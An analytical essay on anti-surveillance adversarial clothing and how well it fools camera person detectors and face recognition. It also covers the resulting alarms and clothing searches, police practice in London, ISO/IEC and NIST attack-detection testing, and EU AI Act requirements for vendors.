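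That number mostly measures how long he searched. Fast Company's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) puts it at 31.7 million, but neither that article nor TechSpot explains what counts as one test. If a test is one pattern on one image with one detector, then trying a pattern on 240 images with 11 detectors takes 2,640 tests, and the search would have covered about 12,000 patterns.

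hamradio.my's summary of the project's research page lists the 11 models as five person detectors, four face detectors and two face recognition models. One of the person detectors is a version of YOLOv5 copied from the firmware of installed commercial cameras, probably the Flock model file mentioned earlier.

TechSpot reports that Swearingen's patterns can defeat all 11 models, but this refers to the patterns collectively, not to one shirt. Swearingen told Fast Company that he had beaten every model he tested, so that "beating a single model is a solved problem for me", and that he is now looking for one pattern that works across many models. He found that a pattern that beats one model often won't beat several others. This is the important result for the wearer, who can wear only one pattern at a time and doesn't know which model they will meet.

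According to the summary on hamradio.my, patterns covering the whole garment prevented detection in 90% of cases on the public YOLOv5 and in 61.7% (148 of 240) on the version from the camera. If the two tests were otherwise alike, the evader loses about 28 points by having the right architecture but the wrong weights. With only 240 cases, chance alone could move the second figure by about six points either way.

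The test design has some strengths. The project compares every pattern with a plain black garment of the same size and subtracts the black garment's score. If black clothes hide the wearer in 10% of images and the pattern does so in 65%, the pattern scores 55 points. The project also tests on people who were not in the pictures used to design the pattern. But the 61.7% is a share of 240 cases without that subtraction, and hamradio.my doesn't give the figure for black clothes in that test.

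If the project also used those 240 cases to pick its winners, their scores may be inflated by luck. If 1,000 patterns each truly hid the wearer 51% of the time, the best of them would score about 61% or 62% on 240 images by chance alone. Swearingen could easily check for this by testing the winners on a fresh set of images.

None of the listed person detectors seems to be adversarially trained or based on a transformer, the two changes to a vendor's software that are most likely to stop a pattern from working. So we can learn little about either change from the 31 million tests.

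### A wrapped car and a stage demonstration

There is much less physical evidence for noRecognition. According to Wilmore, most of the work in June 2026 was still simulation, and Swearingen hoped to test the patterns in front of real cameras soon.

Swearingen presented the project on 6 August at Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. Kymberlee Price, who sits on the board that selects the conference's presentations, previewed the talk in *Black Hat Talks I'm Excited to Attend This Year (Kymberlee's version)*. She wrote that he would close by holding a printed pattern up to a camera while ten models failed live on stage. Because she was describing the plan before the talk, her account doesn't show whether the demonstration worked.

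Price writes that the patterns face the same architectures that run inside Axon body cameras, Clearview AI and Palantir systems, but doesn't explain how anyone established what those companies run. Even if she is right, the companies have their own weights, so a perfect demonstration would not show that the patterns work against their products. The demonstration of Weckert's shirt that Koebler watched has the same limitation, because it used a camera and a screen running public software, not an installed product.

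The wrapped Toyota Yaris was tested against a commercial product, a Flock camera. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock’s Cameras* describes the video of the test, which went less smoothly than Swearingen's August summary ("We proved it was effective") suggested. Without the wrap, the camera detected a vehicle with more than 90% confidence. Swearingen says it takes no photo below 75%. With the pattern on the body of the car, the camera still detected it, and at some moments the pattern seemed to have no effect. The camera failed to trigger only when the team covered the windows too. Carscoops says hiding the car was difficult because Flock's cameras also use details such as the wheels and the car's heat.

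Either the pattern or the missing windows could have caused the result, since a car without visible windows is unusual input for any detector. To separate the two, the team should have driven the same car past with its body and windows covered in plain grey film. Neither account mentions such a run, which is surprising given the black garments in the digital tests. Neither gives the number of times the car drove past.

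A car is also a poor stand-in for a person. It is rigid, so the pattern keeps its shape, and it has room for a large print, while a shirt folds and covers less. If the pattern barely worked on the Yaris, that is a bad sign for the T-shirt, although the camera uses other cues to detect people and may be easier to fool.

### Who can test a garment on a real camera

Outsiders can buy a consumer camera and test a shirt on it. Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review* tested clothes from several small brands this way. The reviewer set up a camera from Imou, a popular brand in Europe, to send a phone alert whenever it detected a human, then walked past it in ordinary clothes and in each product. The camera did not detect the reviewer in any of the four items from Yelo Pomelo or any of the garments from AntiAI Clothing.

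The clothes did better against Imou's commercial detector than the other evidence suggests they would, since the brands presumably didn't have its model. The detector may be weak. The review reports no walks in a loud but ordinary shirt, and no distances or number of attempts. The same clothes failed against a model that estimates body poses, which the reviewer had trained with a free Google tool.

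Nobody can easily repeat this on the cameras that protesters worry about. Flock refused to sell its products even to IPVM, a company that tests surveillance equipment. NtechLab itself chose the videos it used to show that its algorithms recognized people in Cap_able's clothes. It isn't clear how often sales contracts also restrict what police customers may test or publish.

Vendors have a fair reason to limit access to their detectors, because testers try one pattern after another, just as an attacker would. But secrecy also keeps out people who would tell buyers about a detector's weaknesses. The operator is in the best position to find them. A police force can have an officer walk past a camera in a shirt bought online, then check the log. The evader can't run that test on the installed system, and often the vendor can't either.

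### Schneier's objection

On the morning of Swearingen's Black Hat talk, the security expert Bruce Schneier posted a short comment on adversarial clothing in general, *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026). He calls the clothing a cool idea but worries that it is mostly security theater, a term he popularized for measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. He argues that nobody should trust the clothes until somebody has tested them seriously, and that even a garment that passes may stop working after the next software update.

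No maker of such clothing seems to have replied. On the first point, Swearingen could cite his control garments and 240 test cases, which is more than most brands offer. That still falls short of serious testing, which would need printed clothes, real cameras, and a count of hits and misses by someone other than the seller.

Testing today can't cover a model that doesn't exist yet, so a test result holds, at best, for the version tested. Wearers could accept that limit if they knew when the version changed, but vendors have no reason to tell them. Swearingen's software can produce new patterns every minute, which helps the project keep up but doesn't help someone who already owns a hoodie with an older pattern.

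One answer is that the clothes don't need to work. In the article Schneier quotes, someone named Bell says that none of the products are "tried and tested" but that fashion is also a visible sign of resistance. Vargas (2026), in *Anti-surveillance clothing is getting cheaper, but don’t expect an invisibility cloak*, similarly concludes that the clothes work better as a privacy statement than as reliable protection. That is a good reason to buy a shirt, but it doesn't justify a brand selling the shirt as protection.

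The harm an unreliable shirt does depends on what the wearer would have done without it. Someone who was going to the protest anyway loses little if the shirt fails, and may gain if it works on some of the cameras. But a wearer who trusts the shirt enough to go when they otherwise wouldn't, or to leave their mask at home, could be worse off than if they had never bought it. Schneier is right about this second person. Sellers can't tell which kind of customer is buying, so they should at least print on the label which detectors they tested the shirt against, and when.

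## When the garment identifies its wearer

Adversarial clothing can hide someone from a person detector and still draw attention to them. The vendor can add an alarm for the pattern itself, an investigator can search recordings for anybody wearing it, and people on the street can notice it. A precaution against one of these may not help with the others. For example, a camouflage jacket might not trigger the alarm, but an investigator could still search for "man in camouflage jacket".

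### From a patch detector to an alarm

Ad-YOLO, the detector with an extra "patch" class, outputs a box and a score for every pattern it detects. The vendor turns this into an alarm by setting a threshold for the patch score and tracking each box from frame to frame, so that a passer-by causes one alert instead of one in every frame. The software then sends a picture to the control room, where somebody decides what to do. The alarm works even if the pattern has hidden the person, because it responds to the pattern.

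Ji and colleagues measured how well Ad-YOLO detects the patches themselves. Its AP was 83.91 on patches it hadn't trained on, although it sometimes missed a patch that overlapped another. An operator would also need to know how many people in ordinary clothes set off the alarm. AP doesn't measure that, and Ji and colleagues calculated AP on photographs to which they had added patches.

Ordinary shirts with loud patterns are the most likely cause of false alerts. Checking more frames before sending an alert wouldn't help much, because such a shirt looks nearly the same in all of them.

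### How many alerts are real

Say 1,000,000 people walk past a city's cameras and 100 of them wear adversarial shirts. If the alarm detects 90% of these shirts and wrongly goes off for 0.1% of everybody else, the control room gets 90 true alerts and about 1,000 false ones. Only 8% of the alerts are for adversarial shirts. In general, the share of alerts that are true is

p = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

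where π is the share of passers-by who wear such a shirt, d is the share of those shirts that the alarm detects, and f is the false alarm rate for everybody else. Detecting every shirt would raise p only to 9%. Lowering f to 0.001% would leave about 10 false alerts and raise p to 90%. Half of the alerts are true when f is about 0.009%, or one person in 11,000.

A vendor needs a lot of footage to show that an alarm's false-alert rate, f, is this low. If it ran the alarm on 300,000 ordinarily dressed people without a false alert, it could be 95% confident that f is below 0.001%.

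Face recognition gives an idea of the false-alert rates that police accept. The Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026) expect the system used by British immigration officers to stay within one false alert per 1,000 people, the same 0.1% as in the example. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026) reports 1.7 million scans and 44 arrests in London in the first four months of 2026. At one in 1,000, those scans would have caused 1,700 false alerts, or about 39 for every arrest. The real number may be far lower, but a vendor would need evidence to assume the same of a new alarm for patterned shirts.

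An alarm that is almost useless on an ordinary street works well at a protest where many people have dressed to avoid cameras. If 500 of 10,000 marchers wear adversarial shirts, an alarm with the same 0.1% false alarm rate produces 450 true alerts and about 10 false ones, so about 98% of its alerts are true.

Even a correct alert shows only that somebody is wearing a particular kind of shirt, which is not evidence of a crime. If one wearer in 100 is a burglar, 99% of alerts will concern people who have done nothing wrong, even if the alarm never misidentifies the shirt. Police could reasonably treat an alert as a reason to check the live video, but not as grounds for stopping anyone. A warehouse owner can use the alarm more freely, because anyone inside at three in the morning is of interest whatever they are wearing.

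### What happens after a false alert

Officers let many false alerts through in six London trials of live face recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. Police usually answer worries about such alerts by pointing out that an officer checks each one. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) found that officers dismissed 16 of the 42 alerts that could be analyzed and tried to stop 26 people, four of whom they lost in the crowd. Of the 22 they did stop, 14 were the wrong person. The numbers are small and the software is old.

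An alert for a shirt would be harder to check than an alert for a face in one respect. An officer can compare two faces, but nobody can tell by eye whether an unfamiliar print is adversarial. The check would work only for published designs that the control room has on file.

A stop can also go badly when the officers have doubts. In February 2024 the software matched Shaun Thompson, a community worker, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. According to *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), the officers doubted that he was the man they wanted, but they still questioned him, made him prove his identity, and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints. He settled part of his claim, but the judges upheld the later policy of the Metropolitan Police (the Met), as the force announced in *Met wins judicial review over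 use of Live Facial Recognition*.

The Star's *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) reports the Met's position that no false alert has ever led to an arrest. That may be true, but it leaves out what happened to Thompson. Sussex Police's *Standard Operating Procedure for the Overt Operational Deployment of Live Facial Recognition* (2025) tells officers that an alert alone should not ordinarily be enough to arrest or detain someone.

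False alerts may also affect some groups more than others. In *The Met Police's use of live facial recognition branded "chilling" by campaigners* (2025), the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch says that 80% of the people wrongly flagged in London were Black. An alarm for bold patterns would presumably go off more often for people who wear them, including those who wear West African wax prints. A vendor should test for this before selling such an alarm.

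### Searching recordings for a description

Police already search for people by their clothing. 404 Media's *How Cops Use Flock to Track People, Not Cars*, which Bruce Schneier cited on his blog in July 2026, reports that American police departments have done so at least hundreds of times with Flock's cameras. Officers typed a description into a feature called FreeForm, and the software returned matching footage. One search was for a "person wearing orange vest and construction hat", and another was for a heavy-set man in a black and white hat. Some searches mentioned race or signs of political affiliation. A single search could cover many hundreds of cameras.

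Jalopnik's *Surprise, Surprise* lists more searches from the same data, including one for a man in a black T-shirt and shorts. It says that FreeForm runs on Flock's Condor cameras, which are separate from the company's license plate readers. Schneier on Security's *Flock Exposes Its AI-Enabled Surveillance Cameras* (2026) describes the Condor as a camera that turns and zooms to follow people. Reporters watched one follow a man through a department store's parking lot. Hively's *Flock Cameras Are Tracking More Than License Plates* (2026) says that private users as well as police can search Flock's data.

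The Next Web's *Flock built an AI tool that lets police search for people* quotes Flock's long-standing statement that its cameras "cannot recognize, identify, or track individuals". A clothing search doesn't return a name, so "recognize" and "identify" may be defensible. But following a person in an orange vest from camera to camera is tracking in the ordinary sense.

Whether an adversarial shirt protects its wearer from such a search depends on how the vendor built the index. Some systems store only the parts of the picture inside person boxes, so they have no image of a person the detector missed. The shirt has to work in every frame, because a single detection puts a clear picture of an unusual print into the index. In the earlier example, the wearer had about an 11% chance of staying undetected in all five frames, so the search tool would have at least one picture of the shirt about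 89% of the time. If the system indexes whole frames instead, hiding from the person detector may not help at all.

A man in a black T-shirt has much less to fear from a clothing search, because it also returns thousands of other people dressed like him. Samantha Cole of 404 Media wrote in January 2026 that the most effective anti-surveillance gear "might already be in your closet". That seems right, at least for clothing search.

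A search can also lead police to the wrong wearer. Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* describes how police arrested a writer in a borrowed Range Rover with the license plate 34 10 DTM. A plate reported stolen from a Los Angeles dealer, 34 03 DTM, had been entered in Flock's system as 34 DTM, without the small digits in the middle, so the two matched. Flock said the software had worked as intended, since police want alerts for partial matches, and that officers should check the rest. In the same week, Flock's cameras were tracking four other cars in Minnesota with similar plates. A shirt from a print run of a thousand is also only a partial match, because if a burglar wears one, every other owner fits the description.

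### The one-off print

An evader can avoid that problem by having a pattern made for them alone. No vendor can have trained on it, and filters and patch detectors tend to do badly on kinds of pattern they haven't seen. But nobody else wears it, so any two recordings of the print show the same person, unless the wearer has lent out the shirt.

An investigator needs only one good picture or a short description to search for the print. The vendor would want many labeled pictures to harden a detector against it, and would hardly bother for one person evading one customer's system.

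The table compares three garments in a city of 1,000,000 people. The numbers of wearers are invented, and the last column assumes that the investigator also knows the person's height and shoes, which together fit one person in 50:

| Garment | People who own it | Candidates who also fit the height and shoes |
|---|---|---|
| Plain black T-shirt | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Published adversarial design | 100 | 2 |
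| One-off print | 1 | 1 |

A published design is nearly as revealing as a one-off if few people wear it.

A one-off print becomes riskier when worn repeatedly because it can link sightings on different days. If cameras record the print at a demonstration on Monday and outside a shop on Thursday, and the wearer pays by card in the shop, an investigator can also identify the wearer at the demonstration. Ordinary clothes don't link sightings this way unless they are very recognizable.

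The print may also be less new to the vendor than the evader thinks. Ji and colleagues found that patches computed against the same model looked much alike, while patches computed against different models varied greatly. Their detector did almost as well with patches it had never seen (an AP for people of 77.82) as with those it had trained on (78.70). All of these patches came from one method. So if a hundred evaders each compute a private pattern on the same public detector, a vendor can compute a few of its own and may cover most of theirs, though each evader would still be the only person wearing that exact print.

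Twenty friends could share a pattern, probably without the vendor ever learning of it, and a sighting would leave 20 candidates instead of one. However, an investigator who identified one of them would have a lead to the other 19. A fabric that can switch its pattern off would reduce the problem, provided the wearer remembers to switch it off out of the cameras' view.

### Stops for avoiding a camera

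The best-known case of police stopping somebody for avoiding a camera happened in Romford, east London, on 31 January 2019, during a Metropolitan Police face recognition trial. A man covered the lower part of his face, walked past the police van and was fined £90. Tony Thompson's *Pedestrian fined for covering face during facial recognition trial* (2019) reports that the fine was for disorderly behavior, although people often describe it as a fine for hiding from the camera, as the article's own headline does.

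Accounts of the confrontation differ. Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, was there and told The Independent that the officers became "accusatory and aggressive" and that the man then swore at them (*Police stop people for covering their faces from facial recognition camera*). The Met told the Romford Recorder that he had been acting suspiciously, and that he became aggressive and threatened officers after they stopped him (*Man fined after covering his face during police technology trial*). Fussey and Murray, one of whom watched unreleased film of the incident, describe an escalating confrontation without saying who was at fault.

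The man avoided the van's cameras by covering his face, but this led to a closer scan by an officer, who photographed his face with a handheld device early in the encounter. The police compared the photo with the watchlist and found no match.

Police arrested four other people who had avoided the cameras that day. One had hidden their face with a hood, and a handheld check matched them to someone wanted for a serious offense. The other three were arrested for drugs. Fussey and Murray counted only two arrests from the van's own alerts, though the newspapers reported three.

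A police officer could take this as proof that avoiding a camera is a good sign of guilt. Checking that would require the number of people whom officers stopped for the same reason and let go, which no source gives. The Independent mentions several others, including a student who had pulled up his hood.

Officers also applied the idea unevenly. Before two trials in Soho in December 2018, commanders told them to consider stopping people who deliberately avoided the cameras. Police reported no such stops there, even in crowded Leicester Square, although Carlo says she saw one. In much quieter Romford, police made enough arrests of this kind that they ran short of officers and ended the trial early.

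British guidance is now clearer. The College of Policing's *Where* (2022), part of its national guidance, says signs should give people time to use "their right not to walk into the zone". Sussex Police remind officers that avoiding the zone is not an offense, and the Home Office tells its own officers that avoidance alone is "insufficient grounds for further inquiry". Both add that officers may still approach somebody whose behavior is suspicious for other reasons. An undated Big Brother Watch post, *Can we take your details*, says police still stop people who cover their faces.

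Police are also bringing back handheld scans. The London Assembly's *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* (2026) reports that the Metropolitan Police is giving officers mobile devices that can identify people on the spot. The Met describes this as a six-month pilot with a small number of trained users.

None of the people in Romford wore adversarial clothing, and there seems to be no record of police stopping anyone over such a garment. A patterned shirt leaves the face uncovered, so an officer may see no attempt to hide. If the officer learned the shirt's purpose from a control room alarm, the attempt would be clear, and the shirt would not protect the wearer from a handheld face scan.

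### Patterns that look ordinary

The obvious solution is to make the pattern look like normal clothing. The evidence that this works on people is the survey mentioned earlier, in which the camouflage texture AdvCaT scored close to one ordinary print for naturalness and well below another. Camouflage can therefore pass for clothing, but participants rated how natural the pattern looked, not whether they would notice or remember someone wearing it on the street. A full camouflage outfit, for example, stands out in a shopping center even if it is a real army uniform.

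Nobody seems to have published a test of whether passers-by notice adversarial clothes. Researchers could run one cheaply by having an actor walk through a station in an adversarial shirt, a loud ordinary shirt or a plain one, and asking people a minute later what the actor was wearing.

Koebler's description of Weckert's shirt hints at what such a test might find. He writes of a button-down with "flowery, blurry globs of green and pink", which sounds ordinary enough to wear without drawing comment, but those words also work as a search phrase. A natural look helps with neighbors and police officers, and perhaps with alarms trained on garish patches. It helps much less against a search, which works better the fewer people wear the print.

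### Making the pattern common

If many people wore the same design, a search for it would return all of them. Nick Tidball, co-founder of the clothing brand Vollebak, says in *Can fashion beat facial recognition?* (Yaacov, 2026) that one celebrity wearing such a garment at a high-profile event would be enough for it to catch on. Vollebak doesn't currently make such clothes, which Tidball says are popular in "the countercultural fashion world".

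If 10,000 people instead of 100 wore the garment in the city of 1,000,000, the control room would receive 9,000 true alerts. Even with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, 90% of all alerts would be correct, but there would be too many to follow up. The investigator who knows the wearer's height and shoes would have 200 candidates instead of two.

But the vendor will also train on a popular design. Ten thousand wearers in one city would make the detector noticeably worse at counting people, and social media would be full of pictures of the shirt. Wide adoption therefore shortens the time for which the shirt hides anyone. It still protects wearers from being singled out, because even after the shirt stops fooling the detector, a search for it can't pick one person out of a crowd wearing the same design.

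Early buyers stand out the most because few other people wear the pattern. noRecognition had 1,138 backers by early September 2026. If they all lived in one city of a million, they would be one person in 880, and in reality there may be one or two in a town. The risk of standing out lasts until others join them, which is a good reason to wait, but if everybody waits, the pattern never becomes common.

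### Wearing the pattern to be seen

Some people wear adversarial clothing to draw attention to surveillance. Weckert told Koebler that he worried about camera software that detects people lying on the ground, because it could send the police to homeless people. A shirt can start a conversation about that even if the camera detects the wearer every time, so software updates don't defeat its purpose.

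Wearing the shirt as a protest works only if people recognize it as one. A natural-looking pattern helps someone evade detection, but a stranger who sees green and pink flowers won't connect them with cameras. A plain T-shirt printed with "I do not consent to this camera" would be clearer and needs no optimization. The adversarial pattern can also demonstrate its effect by making the wearer's detection box disappear, but only if there is a screen nearby to show it.

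Wearers who accept being seen by the people around them may not have accepted being searchable later. Some of the Flock searches referred to signs of political affiliation, and an anti-surveillance shirt could easily become one. In May 2026, the Met also used live face recognition at a protest for the first time, at an anti-immigration march in central London. This does little harm to a campaigner whose name is already public, but it could do great harm to somebody whose employer or immigration status makes attendance risky. That person is probably better off in a dull jacket.

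## What testing standards and law require of vendors

Face recognition vendors can have a laboratory test whether masks and printed photographs fool their software, and an international standard defines the error rates that the laboratory reports. No such standard seems to exist for person detectors, the models that adversarial clothing is designed to fool. From December 2027, European law will require some vendors to protect their models against adversarial examples, but cameras that only detect people will mostly be exempt.

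### Impostors and concealers

The standard is ISO/IEC 30107, from two international bodies that publish technical standards. ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 1* (2023) defines a *presentation attack* as a presentation to a biometric system's capture equipment with the goal of interfering with the system's operation. A biometric system recognizes people by characteristics such as their face, fingerprints or way of walking. The attack instrument can be any object or bodily characteristic, for example a mask, a photograph or a deliberately altered fingerprint. *Presentation attack detection*, or PAD, is the automated step that separates attacks from genuine presentations. (It has no connection with PAD, the patch filter from 2024.)

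An *impostor* wants the system to recognize them as somebody else, like a thief who holds a photo of a phone's owner up to the phone. A *concealer* wants the system not to match them to anyone in its database, like a banned gambler who wears a silicone mask into a casino. Someone trying to evade face recognition on a street camera is a concealer.

The standard covers only what happens in front of the sensor. It leaves out tampering with the camera or its data connection, as well as *morphing*, in which somebody applies for a passport with a photo blended from two people's faces so that both can use it.

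Whether something counts as an attack depends on the person's goal, but ISO/IEC note that presentation attack detection (PAD) cannot infer intent. A commuter with a scarf over their nose gives the software the same image whether they are cold or hiding.

### The error rates in an example

ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric presentation attack detection — Part 3* (2023) defines error rates for presentation attack detection (PAD). The *attack presentation classification error rate* (APCER) is the share of attacks using one type of instrument that PAD classifies as genuine. The *bona fide presentation classification error rate* (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that PAD classifies as attacks. Both rates measure the PAD step alone.

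The *concealer attack presentation non-identification rate* (CAPNIR) measures how the whole system handles concealers. It is the share of concealers, all using one type of instrument, whose identity is not among those the system returns. For some uses, the tester counts only the cases in which the system returns no identity.

Suppose a railway station has face recognition with a watchlist and a PAD step. A laboratory sends 1,000 people with uncovered faces past the camera, then 200 people who are on the watchlist, 100 in silicone masks and 100 in patterned glasses. PAD wrongly flags 20 of the 1,000, so BPCER is 2%. It misses 5 of the people in masks and 40 of those in glasses, so APCER is 5% for masks and 40% for glasses. The system returns the right name for 25 of the people in glasses, a wrong name for 15 and no name for 60, so CAPNIR is 75%, or 60% if wrong names aren't counted.

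CAPNIR can overstate the operator's problem. Some of the 75 people may have set off the PAD alarm, so a guard would know that somebody is in disguise but not who. At most 40 of the 100 got past the camera without setting off the alarm or being identified.

Pooling the masks and glasses would give a miss rate of 22.5%, but ISO/IEC want testers to rate each type separately. In their example, one system stops nine of ten types of attack instrument every time and never stops the tenth, so it detects 90% of attacks. A second system detects 85% of attacks of every type. The first is worse for security, because anyone who discovers the tenth type gets through every time. It is better only if something else keeps attackers from using that type.

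### A mask, a pair of glasses and a shirt

A printed mask at a border gate clearly falls within the standard. An impostor with a stolen passport wears a paper mask of the owner's face, and the gate compares the mask with the photo on the passport's chip. Printed faces are among the best-known attacks, so a laboratory will probably test something similar.

Patterned glasses worn in front of a street camera with face recognition also fit the definition, this time as a concealer's instrument, because it doesn't require the person to cooperate with the system. But the standard describes how to test and report, and largely leaves the choice of instruments to the tester. A silicone mask can fool many products, while an attacker computes adversarial glasses for a particular model. To test such glasses properly, a laboratory would need the vendor's model or would have to hope that glasses made for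 another model also fool it. Many laboratories will probably leave them out of their tests.

The shirt is the hardest case. If the camera only detects and counts people, the standard doesn't apply because there is no biometric system to attack. But if the software searches for faces only inside person boxes, the shirt also stops face recognition, and its wearer is a concealer. On a plain reading this is a presentation attack, although a vendor could argue that the person detector runs before the biometric part of the system.

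Even then, the main error rate doesn't capture the problem, because PAD never receives a face to judge and so can't classify the attack as genuine. ISO/IEC have a separate *non-response rate* for attacks that get no reaction from the equipment, and give the example of a fake finger so unrealistic that the sensor ignores it. A concealer wants this lack of response, though it would defeat an impostor.

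The shirt would count as a success for its wearer under CAPNIR only if the laboratory runs the complete system on film of people walking past. If the laboratory gives the software ready-made pictures of faces, the test skips the person detector and the shirt can have no effect.

### NIST's 2023 evaluation

*Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports on the largest public test of presentation attack detection (PAD) software. The test covered 82 algorithms from 45 developers, which NIST accepted in January and February 2023. The algorithms worked only from stored pictures and videos of faces, without extra sensors or any interaction with the person. NIST used about 20,000 attack images or videos in nine categories and about 21,000 genuine ones.

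The developers could submit software for detecting impersonation, evasion or both. All 82 algorithms attempted impersonation and only 27 attempted evasion, the task that matters for concealers. The table gives the APCER of the best algorithm in each row on still images, with the threshold set so that BPCER is 1%. NIST kept some attack types secret:

| Attack | Evasion task | Impersonation task |
|---|---|---|
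| Photo or tablet held up to the camera | 0.9% | 0% |
| The same, zoomed in to hide the edges | 6% | 0.5% |
| Silicone mask over the whole head | 5% | 0% |
| Protective face mask | 0% | – |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 13% | 7% |
| Undisclosed type 2 | 12% | – |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 62% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 5 | 0% | – |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 14% | 1.2% |
| Undisclosed type 9 | 5.2% | – |

The best algorithm differs from row to row, so no single product achieved every result in the evasion column. Ngan and colleagues found that averaging the scores of four good algorithms beat the best single one on most evasion attacks.

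For type 4, both tasks used the same number of images, yet the best evasion algorithm missed 62% of them and the best impersonation algorithm missed 13%. Part of the gap may be due to the number of entries, because the best of 82 impersonation algorithms will usually beat the best of 27 evasion algorithms. Ngan and colleagues also think developers may be designing the two functions for different attacks. Stopping impostors is probably more profitable, since a bank loses money when somebody opens an account with another person's face.

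Presentation attack detection (PAD) can't infer intent. NIST counted every picture of someone in a surgical or cloth mask as an attack, and two algorithms flagged all 1,209. On a street in flu season, the same algorithms would flag everyone wearing a mask for their health.

The 1% setting is also too loose for street use, because it allows ten times the false alert rate that the Home Office accepts for face recognition. The same rate is tolerable at a passport gate, where a traveler can step back and try again.

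NIST chose only attacks that were already public, so developers could have prepared for all of them. But it didn't announce which ones it would use, to discourage tuning to specific attacks. Afterwards it named only those that several developers could detect, so we can't tell whether patterned glasses are among the attacks it didn't name.

The pictures also show a single cooperative person with a neutral expression near the center of the frame, while street cameras capture small faces from above and from the side. A vendor can't cite these results as evidence of how its street cameras perform.

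The algorithms are now almost four years old, and NIST doesn't seem to have published a second PAD round. A later report in the same program, *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B* (Ngan and Grother, 2025), is about detecting morphed photos.

### Testing a person detector without a standard

No standard or procurement test for video analytics seems to include adversarial patterns. A city that buys a person detector has to design its own test or trust the vendor's.

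A city could borrow the rule that a detector is judged by the type of attack it handles worst. Across the four sets of clothes that Zhang and colleagues made, the adversarially trained detector, AdvOD, missed the wearer in an average of 38.67% of frames, and the detector with the IDBD filter did so in 50.39%. A city that compared averages would buy AdvOD. Under the worst-type rule it should buy IDBD, which had the better worst result, though nobody had made clothes designed to beat IDBD.

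ISO/IEC also use *attack potential*, which combines the attacker's knowledge, skill, resources and motivation. A tender for cameras could set three levels: a shirt anybody can buy, a pattern computed on public models, and a pattern computed on the vendor's own model. AdvOD would do very well at the lowest level and badly at the highest. A vendor can honestly report only a low-level result, but the buyer needs to know which level was tested.

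The highest level requires the vendor to give its model to a laboratory under a confidentiality agreement. The laboratory should follow NIST's example and keep some of its test patterns secret, or vendors will train their models on them.

Passing even a good test would show only that the tested version of a detector withstood the patterns in the test. In an ordinary test of biometric accuracy, adding more people barely changes the error rates. ISO/IEC warn that this isn't true for attacks, because results for one set of attack instruments may not hold for another. Their example is fake fingerprints, where varying the material, thickness and moisture gives tens of thousands of types. Testing them all would take hundreds of thousands of presentations, and a new material could still get through. There are far more possible shirt patterns than fingerprint materials. Only the certified defenses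 described earlier offer assurance beyond the patterns tested.

### The duty to resist adversarial examples

The EU's AI Act permits "high-risk" systems but subjects them to special requirements. Vendors must make these systems resilient against outsiders who exploit weaknesses to change the systems' behavior. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" among the threats, a description that fits an adversarial shirt.

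The vendor must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for such attacks, but only "where appropriate". The rule sets no maximum success rate for attacks, no test and no deadline for dealing with a new pattern. Adversarial training would count as prevention, and retraining on a published design as a response. A vendor might argue that neither is appropriate while hardly anyone wears such clothes.

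Before the Act became law, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2023) recognized that methods for securing AI models have limits. It concluded that a vendor may still comply by reducing the risk outside the model, but that compliance may not be feasible for some high-risk systems based on new AI techniques. For a camera system, reducing the risk outside the model could mean adding a thermal sensor or a guard who watches the video. The results for adversarial clothing support JRC's caution, since even the hardened detectors remained vulnerable to adaptive patterns.

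The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to declare that their products meet basic cybersecurity requirements. A high-risk AI system that meets these requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, to the extent that the declaration covers what Article 15 requires. It is unclear whether a declaration mostly about passwords and firmware would cover attacks that use patterned clothing.

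Complying with Article 15 also makes it harder for protesters to hide, even though the Commission treats face recognition as high-risk partly because of its chilling effect on freedom of assembly.

### Which cameras count as high-risk

Biometrics is the first item in Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain what that item covers. The Commission published the draft for consultation on 19 May 2026, so details may change.

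Remote biometric identification is high-risk. This means identifying people without their active involvement by comparing their biometric data with a database, as a street camera with a watchlist does. (Some police uses of live identification in public are banned outright.)

Plain person detection falls outside this item. The European Commission gives the examples of counting passengers on a train and warning drivers about trespassers on the tracks, reasoning that these systems detect only that somebody is there and don't use biometric data. Most of its examples involve thermal cameras, but the same reasoning applies to ordinary cameras. Software that follows a fleeing suspect by clothing color and body outline also falls outside the item, so a clothing search like Flock's probably does too.

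The Kottbusser Tor software, which looks for punches and kicks, doesn't identify anyone either, so it is probably not remote biometric identification, though another item on the list might apply to it. The same is true of an intrusion alarm in a warehouse.

Border surveillance is one exception. A thermal camera that detects people on a railway line isn't high-risk, but the European Commission considers one that detects people crossing a border at an unauthorized place high-risk under the separate item on migration. Even if the two systems ran identical models, only the second vendor would have to consider adversarial clothing.

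A person detector can also fall into the high-risk class through its use in face recognition. When several AI systems work together and their joint output materially influences a decision about a person, the European Commission treats them as one system, so that vendors can't avoid the rules by splitting up a product. A person detector that selects the image areas for face recognition would therefore probably be part of a high-risk system. Its vendor would have to consider shirts that hide the wearer from the detector so that no face is compared, an attack that a PAD test on pictures of faces can't include.

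At a passport gate, by contrast, PAD tests cover the printed mask well, but the Act exempts a gate that only compares a traveler with their own passport, because that is verification. The gate becomes high-risk if it also checks the face against a criminal database. Face scanners that let staff into a power plant are exempt too. So PAD testing concentrates on impostors, while the Act's rule on biometrics mostly concerns systems whose likely attackers are concealers.

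### Dates and older systems

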